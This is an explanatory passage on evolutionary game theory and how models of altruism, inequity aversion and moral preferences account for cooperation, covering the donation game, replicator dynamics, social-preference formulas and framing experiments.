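# Moral preferences in evolutionary game models of cooperation

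## What is a game model of cooperation, and why is selfless behaviour hard to fit into one?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in the early 1970s with an analysis of fights between animals, and economists, anthropologists and philosophers have since applied it to human conduct. Its best-known problem is explaining cooperation, in which an individual gives something up so that another can benefit. Moral preferences are one possible explanation. In the broad sense, the term covers any concern for other people's welfare, for fairness or for right conduct. For about three decades, researchers have studied whether agents with such concerns can persist in competition with agents who lack them.

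*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) distinguishes a genetic meaning of "evolutionary", in which genes fix behaviour and successful types leave more offspring, from a cultural one, in which individuals imitate whoever is doing well. Neither requires clever players, since bacteria and viruses can play these games and a human imitator only needs to notice who is better off.

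### The donation game

A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The donation game, which *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) treats as the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves, has two players with two strategies each. To cooperate is to pay a cost c so that the other player receives a larger benefit b. To defect is to do nothing. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a player earns the following:

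| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Either way, defecting earns 1 more, which is the cost saved by not cooperating. But if both players reason like this, each earns 0, when each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

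Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. It is defined by the order of its four payoffs, from highest to lowest: exploiting a cooperator (3), mutual cooperation (2), mutual defection (0), and cooperating with a defector (−1). Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player would prefer to deviate alone. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting.

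### From one encounter to a population

Nash equilibrium was made for players who compare their options. In evolutionary models, each individual instead has a strategy that fully specifies what it does in any situation it may meet. Most of the population is of one type, the resident, and a rare type, the mutant, invades if it spreads. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it does better than any rare alternative.

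Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, states the condition as follows. Call the resident strategy R and the mutant strategy M. Let w(R, M) be what an R-player earns against an M-player, and likewise for the other pairings, and let mutants make up a small share ε of the population. If pairs form at random, R is stable against M when, for every small enough ε,

(1 − ε)·w(R, R) + ε·w(R, M) > (1 − ε)·w(M, R) + ε·w(M, M).

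The left side is the average earnings of a resident, who mostly meets residents and occasionally a mutant. The right side is the same average for a mutant. Because ε is small, the first term on each side nearly always determines whether R is stable. R is stable if w(R, R) exceeds w(M, R), and unstable if w(R, R) is smaller. If the two are equal, stability depends on how each type fares against mutants, and R is stable only if w(R, M) exceeds w(M, M).

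Nash equilibrium lacks that tie-breaking clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) illustrates the difference with a game in which two players of strategy A earn 2 each, while every other pairing gives both players 1. Everyone playing B is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to A alone gains nothing. That player also loses nothing, so an A-player can survive among B-players, and as soon as two A-players meet, they earn 2 each and A begins to spread.

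In the donation game, only defection meets the condition. If the residents are defectors, they earn 0 from each other and 3 from the occasional cooperator, an average of 3ε. The cooperating mutants average −1 + 3ε, so defectors are ahead by 1 however many mutants there are. If the residents are cooperators, they earn 2 from one another, but a rare defector earns 3 from them, so defection spreads.

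Alger draws a more general conclusion from the same inequality. In a population that plays an evolutionarily stable strategy, no other strategy earns more against the residents, so each individual behaves as if it were choosing whatever is best for its own fitness. This selfishness follows from comparing payoffs, without any assumption about the individuals' character.

The stability test shows whether a rare type can get in, but it gives no picture of the change over time. For that, modellers use the replicator equation. Let x stand for the share of cooperators in a very large population, π(C) for a cooperator's average payoff and π(mean) for the average over everyone. Then

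dx/dt = x·[π(C) − π(mean)],

so a type grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. The usual assumption is that the population is well mixed: the chance of meeting a cooperator equals the share of cooperators. In the donation game a cooperator then averages 2x − (1 − x), or 3x − 1, and a defector averages 3x. The population mean is 2x. Put these into the equation and it becomes

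dx/dt = −x(1 − x),

which is negative for every mixture of the two types. Traulsen and Hauert give the exact solution, and their verdict on it is short: "Cooperators are doomed and disappear." A population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators is down to half after about 4.6 units of time and to 1 per cent after about 9.2. The mean payoff falls with them, from 1.98 to 0.02. Selection in this model makes the population steadily poorer, because at each moment the better-paid type is the one that lives off the other.

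### Copying with mistakes

Real populations are finite, and individuals do not always imitate the right person. Computer simulations therefore tend to replace the replicator equation with a rule for single acts of copying. A player compares its own payoff with that of another player and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − other's payoff) / K]).

Szabó and Tőke used this rule in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, an early simulation of players who interact with their neighbours. As the noise, K, approaches zero, players copy anyone who earns more than they do and nobody who earns less. A larger K permits what Szabó and Tőke call "irrational choices", in which a player adopts the strategy of someone worse off. A cooperator earning −1 who compares itself with a defector earning 3 switches with probability 0.98 at K = 1, 0.60 at K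 = 10 and 0.51 at K = 100, which is close to chance. Some authors write the rule with an intensity of selection w in place of 1/K, so strong selection means low noise.

Noise weakens selection against cooperators but does not reverse it. In a population of N players, a mutant with neither advantage nor disadvantage eventually takes over with probability 1/N. A single cooperator among 99 defectors would therefore have a 1 per cent chance if cooperating carried no disadvantage. At K = 1000, where payoffs barely influence copying, Traulsen and Hauert's approximation for weak selection gives the cooperator a chance of about 0.95 per cent. At K = 1, the chance is practically zero.

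### The standard routes, and giving without a reason

Cooperation is still common in nature, and biologists have found several mechanisms that can sustain it. Kinship works because relatives tend to share genes, so the benefits of a gene for helping often go to others who carry it. Reciprocity works when the same two players meet repeatedly and each can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Reputation lets third parties respond in the same way once they have heard how a player treated someone else. On networks, cooperators who interact only with their neighbours can form clusters and so protect themselves from defectors, as Capraro and Perc (2018) explain in *Grand challenges in social physics*.

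O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, points out that such mechanisms all make cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. If each type met only its own type, the only possible payoffs in the donation table would be 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and cooperators would win easily.

These routes don't explain why people also give in one-shot anonymous games, where strangers meet once and cannot reward, punish or recognise each other later. *Altruism across disciplines* (Clavien and Chapuisat, 2013) cites many laboratory and field studies in which people gave money to strangers while knowing that they would gain neither reputation nor material benefit. The evidence dates back to 1965, when the first comprehensive experimental work on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma appeared, according to *Mathematical foundations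 of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021).

The standard routes to cooperation could still explain selfless behaviour indirectly. Capraro and Perc mention the idea that people internalise behaviours that disadvantage them in the short term but benefit them in the long run, then carry these behaviours into situations where they bring no benefit. This may well be right, but it explains selfless behaviour through a disposition that outlasts the circumstances that rewarded it, rather than through the encounter itself. A model containing only strategies and payoffs has no obvious place for such a disposition.

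### Other games that measure selflessness

The donation game isolates one kind of unselfish act. Researchers use a small stock of other games to isolate the rest.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second player who starts with nothing. The recipient has no say, so the amount given serves as a measure of altruism. The trade-off game also has a single decision-maker, who chooses between two ways of allocating money among other people. One gives everyone the same amount, and the other yields a larger total.

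In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so a responder who turns down a low offer gives up money to punish the proposer. In the trust game, a truster decides how much of a sum to send to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three. The trustee then decides how much to send back, but has no material reason to send anything.

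The sender-receiver game is about honesty. The sender has private information, such as the roll of a die, and reports it truthfully or falsely to the receiver. When the receiver is passive, both players are paid according to one option if the sender tells the truth and another if the sender lies, and only the sender knows the amounts. When the receiver is active, the receiver guesses the information, and the option depends on whether the guess is correct.

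In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a hare, worth 2 for certain, and a stag, worth 3 to each if both pursue it and nothing to a hunter who pursues it alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, so cooperating here risks a loss but does not guarantee one. The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group of any size. Each member may pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by some factor and then shared equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. If the factor is smaller than the number of players, contributors lose money on what they pay in. In a group of four with a doubled pot, for example, each unit paid in returns only half a unit to the payer.

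Capraro and Perc distinguish pure unselfishness, which brings decision-makers no money whatever the other player does, from strategic unselfishness, which may earn them money if the other player responds well. A dictator who gives and a trustee who returns money are purely unselfish, and a theory of self-interest cannot explain their choices. A proposer who offers half, however, may simply fear rejection, and a truster who sends everything may be hoping for a profit.

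### Payoff, fitness and utility

So far, payoff has meant everything a player might gain or care about. Models that include moral preferences have to separate it into three quantities.

Strictly speaking, payoff is the material gain or loss from an encounter. Fitness determines how fast a trait spreads, and in most models it equals payoff or grows with it. Traulsen and Hauert give a common formula, fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff, where w again measures how much the game matters compared with the rest of life. At w = 0.1, an exploited cooperator has a fitness of 0.8 and the defector exploiting it has a fitness of 1.2.

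Utility is a number that ranks options by how much the agent prefers them, and it may differ from the agent's payoff. As Alger explains, it is a device for describing what someone would choose. Economists do not suppose that people carry such a number in their heads and maximise it. Suppose a player would rather have both sides get 2 than get 3 and leave the other with −1. Facing a cooperator, this player prefers to cooperate, even though defecting would give a payoff 1 higher, and payoff drives fitness. Any theory of how moral preferences evolve has to account for the fact that agents act on utility while selection acts on payoffs.

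The gap also means that whether an act is selfish depends on what counts as a gain. Capraro and Perc define selfishness in terms of money, and they acknowledge that a gift that is unselfish by that definition may look selfish once the giver's good feelings are counted too.

### Altruism as an act and as a motive

Clavien and Chapuisat find four meanings of "altruism" in the literature, two about an act's effects and two about the psychology behind it. Reproductive altruism, the biologist's sense, is behaviour that raises the fitness of others and permanently lowers the actor's own. Worker honeybees, for example, spend their lives rearing the queen's offspring and have none themselves. Behavioural altruism is broader and covers any act that benefits others at any kind of cost to the agent, provided the agent can foresee no compensation. Giving money in a one-shot anonymous game qualifies,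 whether or not it affects how many children the giver will have.

An action is psychologically altruistic only if it results solely from a wish to improve the welfare of others, and not even partly from pride, pleasure or the avoidance of pain. Clavien and Chapuisat suspect that the old dispute over whether such altruism exists may never end, because a hidden self-regarding motive is hard to rule out. Most economists use a weaker concept called preference altruism, which is a preference for others' interests at some cost to oneself, whatever the underlying motive.

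An act can be altruistic in one sense and not in another. A bee's labour is reproductively altruistic regardless of what, if anything, the bee thinks. A person who helps out of pure kindness may gain so much from later goodwill that helping raises their own fitness. Researchers sometimes switch between the senses. Clavien and Chapuisat point out that the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher give a purely behavioural definition and then, on the same page, write of "altruistic motives".

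O'Connor argues that evolutionary models explain behaviour, since an organism's psychology affects its fitness only through what the organism does. A model in which cooperation spreads shows only that some trait that produces cooperation would spread too. That trait might be sympathy, guilt or a fear of punishment. To tell these apart, researchers need evidence about actual minds, or a model that represents the motive explicitly.

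A modeller can put a selfless agent into a model in two ways. The first is to write selflessness in as a fixed strategy, as in the donation game above. The agent cooperates, and selection determines whether agents of that kind multiply. Alger objects that this doesn't describe people well. People meet many kinds of situation, and evolution would have had to equip them with an automatic response to each, whereas they seem to understand their situation and choose.

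A model can instead give the agent a preference that guides its choices, so that its behaviour can change with circumstances. If the cost of giving rises from 1 to 2.9, an agent programmed to cooperate still gives, while an agent with a moderate concern for others may well stop. That concern also bears on what the agent does in an ultimatum game, where "always cooperate" doesn't specify a choice. Selection then acts on the preference only through the payoffs of the choices it leads to, which is why economists speak of indirect evolution. Unlike a fixed strategy, a preference may also affect how others treat the agent, if they can detect what it cares about. This may recover some of the payoff that the preference appears to lose in the payoff table.

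## How can concern for others or for fairness be written as a formula?

To give an agent a preference, a modeller has to decide what the agent's utility depends on. The simplest choice is to make it a function of the players' material payoffs. Economists call such preferences social preferences. In *Social Preferences*, a review of the evidence, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude that a large majority of people have them in some form rather than being purely self-interested.

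Researchers have proposed several formulas since 1994. Capraro and Perc point out that all of them depend only on the material payoffs of an action, so two actions that leave everyone with the same money should be equally attractive. Some experiments contradict this, so other models add a separate term for doing what is right.

### A weight on the other player's payoff

The economist John Ledyard proposed the most basic formula in 1994:

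utility = own payoff + α × other player's payoff.

The degree of altruism, α, is the weight an agent gives to another player's payoff relative to its own. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it values a gain to the other player as much as its own. A negative α means spite. With more than two players, α multiplies the sum of everyone else's payoffs. This kind of altruist wants others to have more, whether they are richer or poorer than it is and however they have behaved.

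In the donation game, cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the other player 3, so it changes the agent's utility by 3α − 1. This is positive when α is greater than 1/3. The change is the same whatever the other player chooses, so an agent above the threshold cooperates with both cooperators and defectors. For any cost c and benefit b, the threshold is c/b.

The same agent may give nothing in a dictator game. There, handing over one unit costs 1 and benefits the recipient by 1, so anyone with an α below 1 keeps everything and anyone with an α above 1 gives everything away. Many real dictators give a part. James Andreoni and John Miller used a curved formula in 2002 that allows for this:

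utility = (a × own^k + (1 − a) × other's^k)^(1/k).

With k = 1, the formula is again a weighted sum. With a smaller k, the agent values an extra unit less when the person receiving it already has more. In the limit as k approaches zero, the dictator keeps a fraction a of the money, so a dictator with a = 0.8 gives away 20 per cent.

David Levine's 1998 formula makes altruism depend on who receives it. A player weights the other's payoff by (own α + λ × other's α)/(1 + λ), where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the other player's altruism matters. If λ = 1, two players with an α of 1/2 each put a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff and cooperate in the donation game. If one of them instead meets a selfish player, whose α is 0, their weight on the other's payoff falls to 1/4, which is below the threshold for cooperating, and they defect.

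### Dislike of inequality

Plain altruism can't explain why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, since a rejection makes both players poorer. Spite can, but a spiteful player would never pay to help anyone. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that a dislike of inequality leads people to do both. For two players, their formula is

utility = own payoff − e × (how far the player is behind) − g × (how far the player is ahead).

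Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so e is at least as large as g, and that g lies between 0 and 1. At g = 1/2, a player who is ahead is equally happy to keep a dollar or give it to the other player. At g = 1, they would be willing to throw away a dollar to narrow the gap, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on e. A player with e = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

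In an ultimatum game over one unit, a responder who accepts a share s below one half gets utility s − e(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives 0. The responder therefore rejects any share below e/(1 + 2e), which is one third if e = 1.

In the donation game, mutual cooperation is still worth 2 and mutual defection 0, because neither creates inequality. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector ends up 4 ahead and values the outcome at 3 − 4g, while the cooperator ends up 4 behind and values it at −1 − 4e. Cooperating with a cooperator is therefore better if 2 is greater than 3 − 4g, which means g must be greater than 1/4. No value of e or g makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector.

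If both players have a g above 1/4, the dilemma becomes a coordination problem like the stag hunt, with two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With e and g both at 1/2, a player cooperates only if they think the probability that the other will cooperate is above 3/4. If e rises to 1, that threshold rises to 5/6. If only one player has a g above 1/4, both defect.

The order of moves matters too. Suppose a selfish player moves first, and a second player with g above 1/4 sees the choice before responding. The second player will answer cooperation with cooperation, so the selfish player earns more by cooperating. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments from the 1990s in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

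In larger groups, a player compares their payoff with each other member's and averages the gaps, but doesn't care about inequality among the others. This makes cooperation fragile. In a public goods game with four members and a doubled pot, Fehr and Schmidt's theorem implies that a single member with a g below 1/2 is enough to make zero contributions the only equilibrium, however much the other three care about equality. That member contributes nothing, and the others would rather contribute nothing too than end up with less.

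A strong dislike of being behind discourages contributions when punishment is impossible, but it can support them when members can pay to reduce one another's payoffs after seeing the contributions. One member with this dislike can be enough, because their threat to punish free riders is credible. In the same group of four, a member with e = 2 and a g of at least 1/2 can sustain full contributions from three selfish members, provided that taking away one unit costs the punisher less than about 0.22.

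Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, a model named after equity, reciprocity and competition, likewise assume that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. But they measure standing by the player's share of the total:

utility = m × own payoff − (f/2) × (own share − 1/2)²,

where m is the weight on money and f the weight on a fair share. Because the penalty is squared, small departures from equality hardly matter and large ones matter a lot. A dictator with m = 1 and f = 40 who has 10 units to divide keeps 7.5. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator gives either half or nothing, except at exactly g = 1/2. They acknowledge that some dictator experiments call for a curved version.

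The two formulas also give different predictions when the stakes change. If the sum to be divided doubles, Fehr and Schmidt's dictator gives the same share. The dictator in the last example keeps everything when given 20 units instead of 10, because the money at stake has doubled while the penalty for an unequal share has not changed. Shares make little sense when someone's payoff is negative, so a modeller would have to give both players some starting money before applying the share-based formula to the donation game.

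### Total welfare and the worst-off

In 2002, Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, brought most of these motives into one formula for two players:

utility = (1 − weight) × own payoff + weight × other player's payoff.

The weight on the other player's payoff is ρ when the agent is ahead and σ when the agent is behind. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is a special case. For a player who is ahead, own − g × (own − other's) is the same as (1 − g) × own + g × other's, so ρ = g. The same rearrangement for a player who is behind gives σ = −e. A competitive person has negative weights in both positions. Someone with what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences has positive weights in both, but a larger one when ahead, so they always like to see others gain but care more about those gains when the others have less. If both weights are 1/2, the agent wants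 the largest total payoff.

Their version for larger groups separates concern for the total from concern for the worst-off:

utility = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff].

Here λ is the weight on the common good relative to the agent's own payoff. The parameter δ sets how the common good is measured, from the total payoff of all members at δ = 0 to the payoff of the poorest member at δ = 1. In the donation game, an agent with both parameters at 1/2 cooperates with a cooperator, because cooperating gives a utility of 2.5 and defecting gives 1.75. The same agent defects against a defector, because defecting gives 0 and cooperating gives −0.25.

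Charness and Rabin doubted that inequality was what people objected to. In an ultimatum game, a responder can reduce inequality only by rejecting a mean offer, so the rejection may be retaliation. They therefore devised 29 games that separated the motives, in which 467 participants made 1,697 decisions. Few participants gave up money to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff, and only a minority lowered it even when doing so was free. About half were willing to make a sacrifice that increased inequality, if it cost them little and raised the total payoff. Participants put a lot of weight on the other player's payoff when they were ahead but almost none when they were behind, and if they were behind and the other player had treated them badly, the weight could turn negative.

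This is good evidence against dislike of inequality as the main motive in those games, but social-welfare preferences alone explain behaviour in the ultimatum game less well, because someone who always likes to see others gain would never reject an offer. Charness and Rabin add a third parameter, which lowers both weights when the other player has misbehaved. They also acknowledge that they have not disproved Fehr and Schmidt's theory, because it requires only about 40 per cent of people to dislike inequality.

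The donation game can't settle the dispute. In Charness and Rabin's formula, an agent cooperates with a cooperator if ρ is above 1/4 and with a defector if σ is above 1/4. People who care about others when ahead (ρ above 1/4) but hardly at all when behind (σ near zero) would therefore face the same coordination problem as people who dislike inequality.

### The effective payoff matrix

Once a modeller has chosen a formula, they can work out the utility of every outcome and write it into the payoff table in place of the material payoff. The result is an effective payoff matrix. Players who care about each other behave in the original game as selfish players would in the new one, so all the usual tools for finding equilibria still apply. For the donation game, two of the formulas give the following:

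| Player's choice and other's choice | Material payoff | Altruism, α = 1/2 | Inequity aversion, e = g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | −1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, use a version that covers every symmetric two-player, two-strategy game in which mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection. They set these payoffs to 1 and 0. A cooperator facing a defector gets S, and the defector gets T. Each player weights their own payoff by 1 − Q and the other player's by Q.

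When both players make the same choice, they earn the same amount, and a weighted average of two equal numbers is that number. The 1 and the 0 therefore stay as they are. A cooperator facing a defector earns S while the other earns T, so this outcome is worth (1 − Q)S + QT to the cooperator. For the defector the roles are reversed:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | (1 − Q)S + QT |
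| Player defects | (1 − Q)T + QS | 0 |

Q is the degree of altruism, α, on a different scale. Dividing "own payoff + α × other's payoff" by 1 + α makes the two weights add up to one without changing how an agent ranks the outcomes. The weight on the other player's payoff is then Q = α/(1 + α). The threshold of α = 1/3 in the donation game becomes Q = 1/4, which equals the threshold for g because g is also the weight on the other's payoff when the two weights add up to one.

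At Q = 1/2, which corresponds to α = 1, the two mixed outcomes are both worth (S + T)/2. Szabó and Szolnoki call players with this preference fraternal. Fraternal players act as if they pooled their earnings and split them equally, so they never disagree about which outcome is best. In simulations on a lattice with little noise, fraternal populations reached the highest possible total payoff.

Szabó and Szolnoki trace the matrix to work by Alan Grafen and John Maynard Smith around 1980 on contests between related animals. The matrix predicts what players who care about others will do, but not whether selection, which acts on material payoffs, would favour them. In Szabó and Szolnoki's model, all players have the same fixed Q and change their strategies to raise their utility, so the model cannot show whether a higher Q would spread.

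### The lovers' dilemma

Completely selfless players (Q = 1) consider only each other's payoffs, which leads them to cooperate in the donation game but can lead them to defect in other games. The effective matrix stays the same if S is exchanged with T and Q with 1 − Q, so perfectly selfless players behave exactly as selfish players would in a game with S and T swapped. For some payoffs, that game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish players defect.

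Szabó and Szolnoki call this the lovers' dilemma and illustrate it with O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi". A poor husband pawns his watch to buy combs for his wife's long hair, while she sells her hair to buy a fob for his watch.

Suppose two lovers each have a treasure worth 1 to its owner, and selling it costs the seller 2 and brings the other a gift worth 1. If both keep their treasures, each has 1. If only one sells, the seller ends up with −1 and the other with 2. If both sell, each has 0. Selfish lovers would both keep their treasures. Perfectly selfless lovers would both sell, because selling raises the other's payoff from 1 to 2 if the other keeps, and from −1 to 0 if the other sells. Both would then end up with 0, when they would have had 1 if both had kept their treasures.

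The problem comes from gifts that cost the giver more than they benefit the recipient. Under the rule derived for altruists, an agent makes such a gift only if α is greater than c/b, which is 2 here, or equivalently if Q is greater than 2/3. A fraternal player would not make the gift, because it reduces the total payoff. The problem can arise only among people who care more about others than about themselves.

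### Strategic altruism and the design of rules

Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, examine complete selflessness using Berge equilibrium, an alternative to Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires that no player could do better by changing their own choice, while a Berge equilibrium requires that no player's opponents could do better for that player by changing theirs, even if they all changed together. They call this strategic altruism because the selflessness lies in how people play, not in their preferences about outcomes. With two players, it leads to the same choices as Q = 1, and in the prisoner's dilemma it produces mutual cooperation.

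One question is whether people who care about others or about fairness would be easier to govern. Suppose a planner who doesn't know people's preferences wants to write rules, such as a voting procedure, that lead to a good outcome whatever those preferences are. For every possible set of preferences, the equilibria under the rules must produce all the outcomes the planner considers good and no others.

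Savva and colleagues prove that strategic altruists make it harder for a planner to achieve goals. If people may rank the options in any strict order, and the planner never wants an outcome when everyone prefers some other one, then the only achievable goals are dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets their favourite. With selfish players, this result holds only when there are two of them. Savva and colleagues also prove that any goal achievable with strategic altruists is achievable with selfish players, but that with three or more people, some goals are achievable only with selfish players. They call this difference an "altruism tax".

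One of their examples shows where the difficulty comes from. Three people choose among a, b and c. The planner accepts any option that is the favourite of the second or the third person, which here means a or b. If the players are selfish, the planner can let the first person name one of the other two, who then chooses. Now suppose that the players are strategic altruists, that b is the first person's least favourite option and that a is the third person's. In an equilibrium that produces b, the other two must be unable to get the first person anything better. Every other option is better for the first person, so the first person's message must force b whatever the others do. By the same argument, in an equilibrium that produces a, the third person's message must force a. But the first and third persons could send these messages at the same time, and no procedure can then produce both a and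 b.

The theorem depends on allowing all possible preferences. Savva and colleagues find an exception in one-to-one matching, such as a marriage market in which everyone would rather have any partner than stay single. There the planner can achieve the set of stable matchings, because no one is better off single than matched, so being single can serve as the result when messages conflict. The theorem also concerns players who give no weight to their own payoffs. Savva and colleagues cite work by Serkan Kucuksenel, who included altruism in preferences, set the planner a less demanding task, and found that more altruism tends to bring public goods provision closer to the efficient level.

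## Why do some models give doing right its own term?

An agent that cares only about how money is divided should find actions with the same payoffs equally attractive, and its preference for one division over another should not depend on what the options are called or what other options are available. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) calls such preferences outcome-based and reviews experiments in which people violate both predictions.

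### Same money, different choices

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) varied the proposer's options in the ultimatum game. In each version the proposer could either keep 8 units and offer 2 or choose a single alternative, which was an equal split in one version and keeping all 10 in another. Responders rejected the 8–2 split more often when the proposer could have split the money equally. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot produce this difference, because it predicts that a responder accepts the 8–2 split if e is below 1/3 and rejects it if e is higher, whatever the alternative was.

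A modeller can explain this result without mentioning morality by letting responders react to what the proposer intended. According to the working-paper version, *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (1999), models fit the data if they combine intentions with preferences over the distribution of money, but not if they include only one of the two. But intentions can't explain similar results in games where the other person does nothing.

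The economist John List ran such a game in 2007. The dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. About 70 per cent gave something, with a peak at $2.50. List then gave other dictators the added option of taking $1 from the recipient. Only 20 per cent took it, yet the peak at $2.50 vanished and the most common choice was to give nothing. If preferences are outcome-based, some dictators might choose the new option, but the rest should give what they would have given without it.

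Some people would rather avoid choosing whether to share. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber found in 2012 that some participants shared when they had to play the dictator game but opted out when they could, taking the full sum and leaving the recipient with nothing. They called these people reluctant sharers. In an earlier experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes, some dictators even paid $1 to leave the game, though they could have stayed and kept everything.

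Social preference models also fail to explain why some people avoid lying. In the sender-receiver game, which Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005, the sender told the receiver which of two options would earn the receiver more. Many senders told the truth at a cost to themselves. Gneezy also had people choose between the same sums in a dictator game, where no lie was necessary, and they chose differently. Sanjiv Erat and Gneezy, among others, later studied lies that benefit both players. When both gain equally, an altruist should lie, and so should someone who dislikes inequality, because the gap between the players stays the same. Capraro and Perc point out that every social preference model predicts that everyone will lie in this case, but a significant proportion of people told the truth.

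### Relabelling the options

*Do the Right Thing* (Capraro and Rand, 2018) uses a trade-off game in which one person decides what three people earn. Either all three get 13 cents, or the decider gets 15 and the other two get 13 and 23. In the "give" version, everyone starts with 13 cents, and the decider can "be nice" by choosing the larger total. In the "equalize" version, the three start with the unequal amounts, and the decider can "be nice" by giving up 2 cents to make them equal. Both versions offer the same final payoffs. Among 498 people recruited online in the United States, 47.2 per cent chose equality when it was the "nice" option, and 5.6 per cent chose it when the larger total was.

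The participants also played a prisoner's dilemma or, in further studies, a dictator game. People who had made the nice choice in the trade-off game were more generous in the other game, whichever choice the nice one was:

| Other game | Option described favourably | Chose equality | Generosity of those who chose equality | Generosity of those who chose the larger total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (498 people) | Equality ("nice") | 47.2% | 49.1% | 22.7% |
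| | Larger total ("nice") | 5.6% | 14.5% | 36.3% |
| Dictator game (379 people) | Equality ("nice") | 49.2% | 40.1% | 18.7% |
| | Larger total ("nice") | 9.3% | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| Dictator game (263 people) | Equality ("more fair") | 55.3% | 36.7% | 18.6% |
| | Larger total ("more generous") | 22.9% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Dictator game with taking (275 people) | Equality ("nice") | 48.2% | 39.6% | 14.2% |
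| | Larger total ("nice") | 13.9% | 8.9% | 26.7% |

Generosity here means the share of people who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and the average share of the money that dictators gave or, in the last study, left unclaimed. Capraro and Rand added the last study because the nice choice had always required doing something, so a person who simply liked to act might have looked moral in both games. The pattern stayed the same when the selfish choice in the dictator game was the one that required action.

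The wording of the trade-off game affects people's choices, which rules out an outcome-based account. Beliefs about other players can't explain the effect either, because nobody else acts in the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate more when it is called the "Community game" than when it is called the "Wall Street game", but the name may only change what they expect the other player to do.

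Capraro and Rand further use the correlations to argue that a general wish to do right also lies behind giving and cooperating. This evidence is weaker. The option with the larger total pays the decider 2 cents more, so when equality is the nice option, the people who reject it include selfish people, who would give little in any game. Participants who chose equality when it was not the nice option are more informative, but there were few of them. The percentages imply about 14 in the first study, where the difference in cooperation was not statistically significant, and between 18 and 30 in each of the others.

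In *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* (2018), Tappin and Capraro argued that the key experiments had prominent confounds, and they designed a refined test in which the wording again changed people's choices. Capraro and Perc cite five papers that replicated the framing effect, though Capraro is an author of four of them.

### Four versions of the moral term

Capraro and Perc bring these results together under the moral preference hypothesis, which holds that people care about following their personal norms as well as about the monetary consequences. A personal norm is a person's own standard of what is right in a given situation. It differs from an injunctive norm, which is what a person believes others approve or disapprove of, and from a descriptive norm, which is what other people actually do.

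Steven Levitt and John List proposed a formula of this kind in 2007:

utility of an action = v(own payoff) + m(action),

where v is the value the person places on the money and m is the moral cost or benefit of the action. They assumed that m depends mainly on whether anyone is watching, how much the action harms others, and whether it accords with social norms and the law. They also assumed that an action harms others more when it pays the agent more. That fails in the ultimatum game, where a responder who rejects a low offer reduces both players' payoffs. Capraro and colleagues consider this a minor defect, which a modeller can repair by letting the moral term depend on other people's payoffs separately.

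Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber made the moral term measurable in 2013. Their formula is

utility = v(own payoff) + γ × N(action),

where N is how socially appropriate the action is and γ is how much the person cares about that. To find N, they described a game to participants and asked them to rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants earned a prize if their rating matched the most common one. They therefore had a reason to report what they thought others would say, which is what an injunctive norm is, instead of their own opinion.

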